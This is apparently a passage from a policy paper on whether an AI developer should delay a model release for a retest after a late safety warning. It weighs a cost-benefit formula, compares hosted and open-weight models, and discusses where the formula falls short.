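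The loss avoided also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. Suppose a flaw would do $100 million of damage a day for ten days, and the developer of a hosted model would notice and shut it down after two. A hold would avoid $200 million, which is below the break-even point for the five-day test, so the developer could reasonably release the model and run the test at the same time. If the model were open-weight, the developer couldn't stop the damage on day two, so a hold would avoid the full $1 billion and would easily be worth it.

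### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats money lost by the developer and harm to everyone else as interchangeable. The company loses money from a delay while strangers suffer most of the harm, so whoever does the calculation will be tempted to overstate the company's loss and understate the harm. Users also lose something when a useful model comes out late, and an honest cost of delay has to include that. Putting a dollar value on deaths is harder still, and many people would reject the attempt.

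It also assumes that catching a flaw avoids the whole loss. Engineers may need another three weeks to fix the problem, or may fix it badly. A retest can wrongly flag a sound model, which adds delay for no benefit. And if the board dismisses a good warning because the calculation came out slightly against acting on it, the tester may not bother to report the next one.

The formula gives almost no guidance on the most extreme harms. If a flaw could do $100 billion of damage, a five-day hold for a retest with a 90% chance of catching it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the flaw is above about 1 in 1,800. But nobody can tell whether the real chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. A board that relied on the formula could justify holding every model again and again. It should instead follow the procedure, which requires new evidence and sets an end date for each hold.

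The harm from more ordinary flaws is also hard to estimate, though less so. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A board that has never considered a type of misuse can't estimate how much harm it would do. The board should therefore try several values for each estimate and see whether its decision changes.

The answer in the example depends especially on how often sound models produce the warning. If the true figure is 30% instead of 10%, the chance of a flaw falls from 14% to about 5%, and the break-even point rises from $396 million to about $1.1 billion. A developer could start to measure that figure by recording in its log, a few months after each late warning, whether the warning turned out to be right.
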